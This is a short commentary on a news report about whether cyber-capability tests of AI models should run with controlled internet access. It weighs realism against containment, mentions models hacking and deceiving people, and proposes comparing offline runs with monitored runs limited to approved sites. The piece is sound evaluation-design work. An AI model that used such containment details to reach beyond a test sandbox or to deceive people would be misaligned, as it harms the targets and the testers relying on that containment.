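Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some specialists now want AI tests to have controlled internet access. The obvious precaution is to keep the tests offline, as security firms have long done with dangerous software, but Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

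Lahav has a point, because a real attacker can download a new tool, look up a flaw published yesterday or write to an employee. A tester can copy common tools and documents onto a closed network, and AISI had allowed internet access mainly so that agents could download tools. New information is harder to copy in advance, and testers can't measure how well a model deceives people if there are no people on the network. Volunteers could stand in for employees without putting the public at risk.

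Offline tests probably lose more realism on some tasks than on others. Reverse engineering a program may not require internet access, while an attack on a company may depend on finding out who works there. Comparing Irregular's offline tests of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's online ones doesn't isolate the effect of internet access, because the targets and scaffolds also differed.

Testers could measure the effect of testing offline by running a small set of tasks both offline and with access to a short list of approved sites, under live monitoring. If the scores are close, they can run the remaining tasks offline. If not, the difference is the minimum safety margin for the offline results, since an attacker can reach more than the approved sites.
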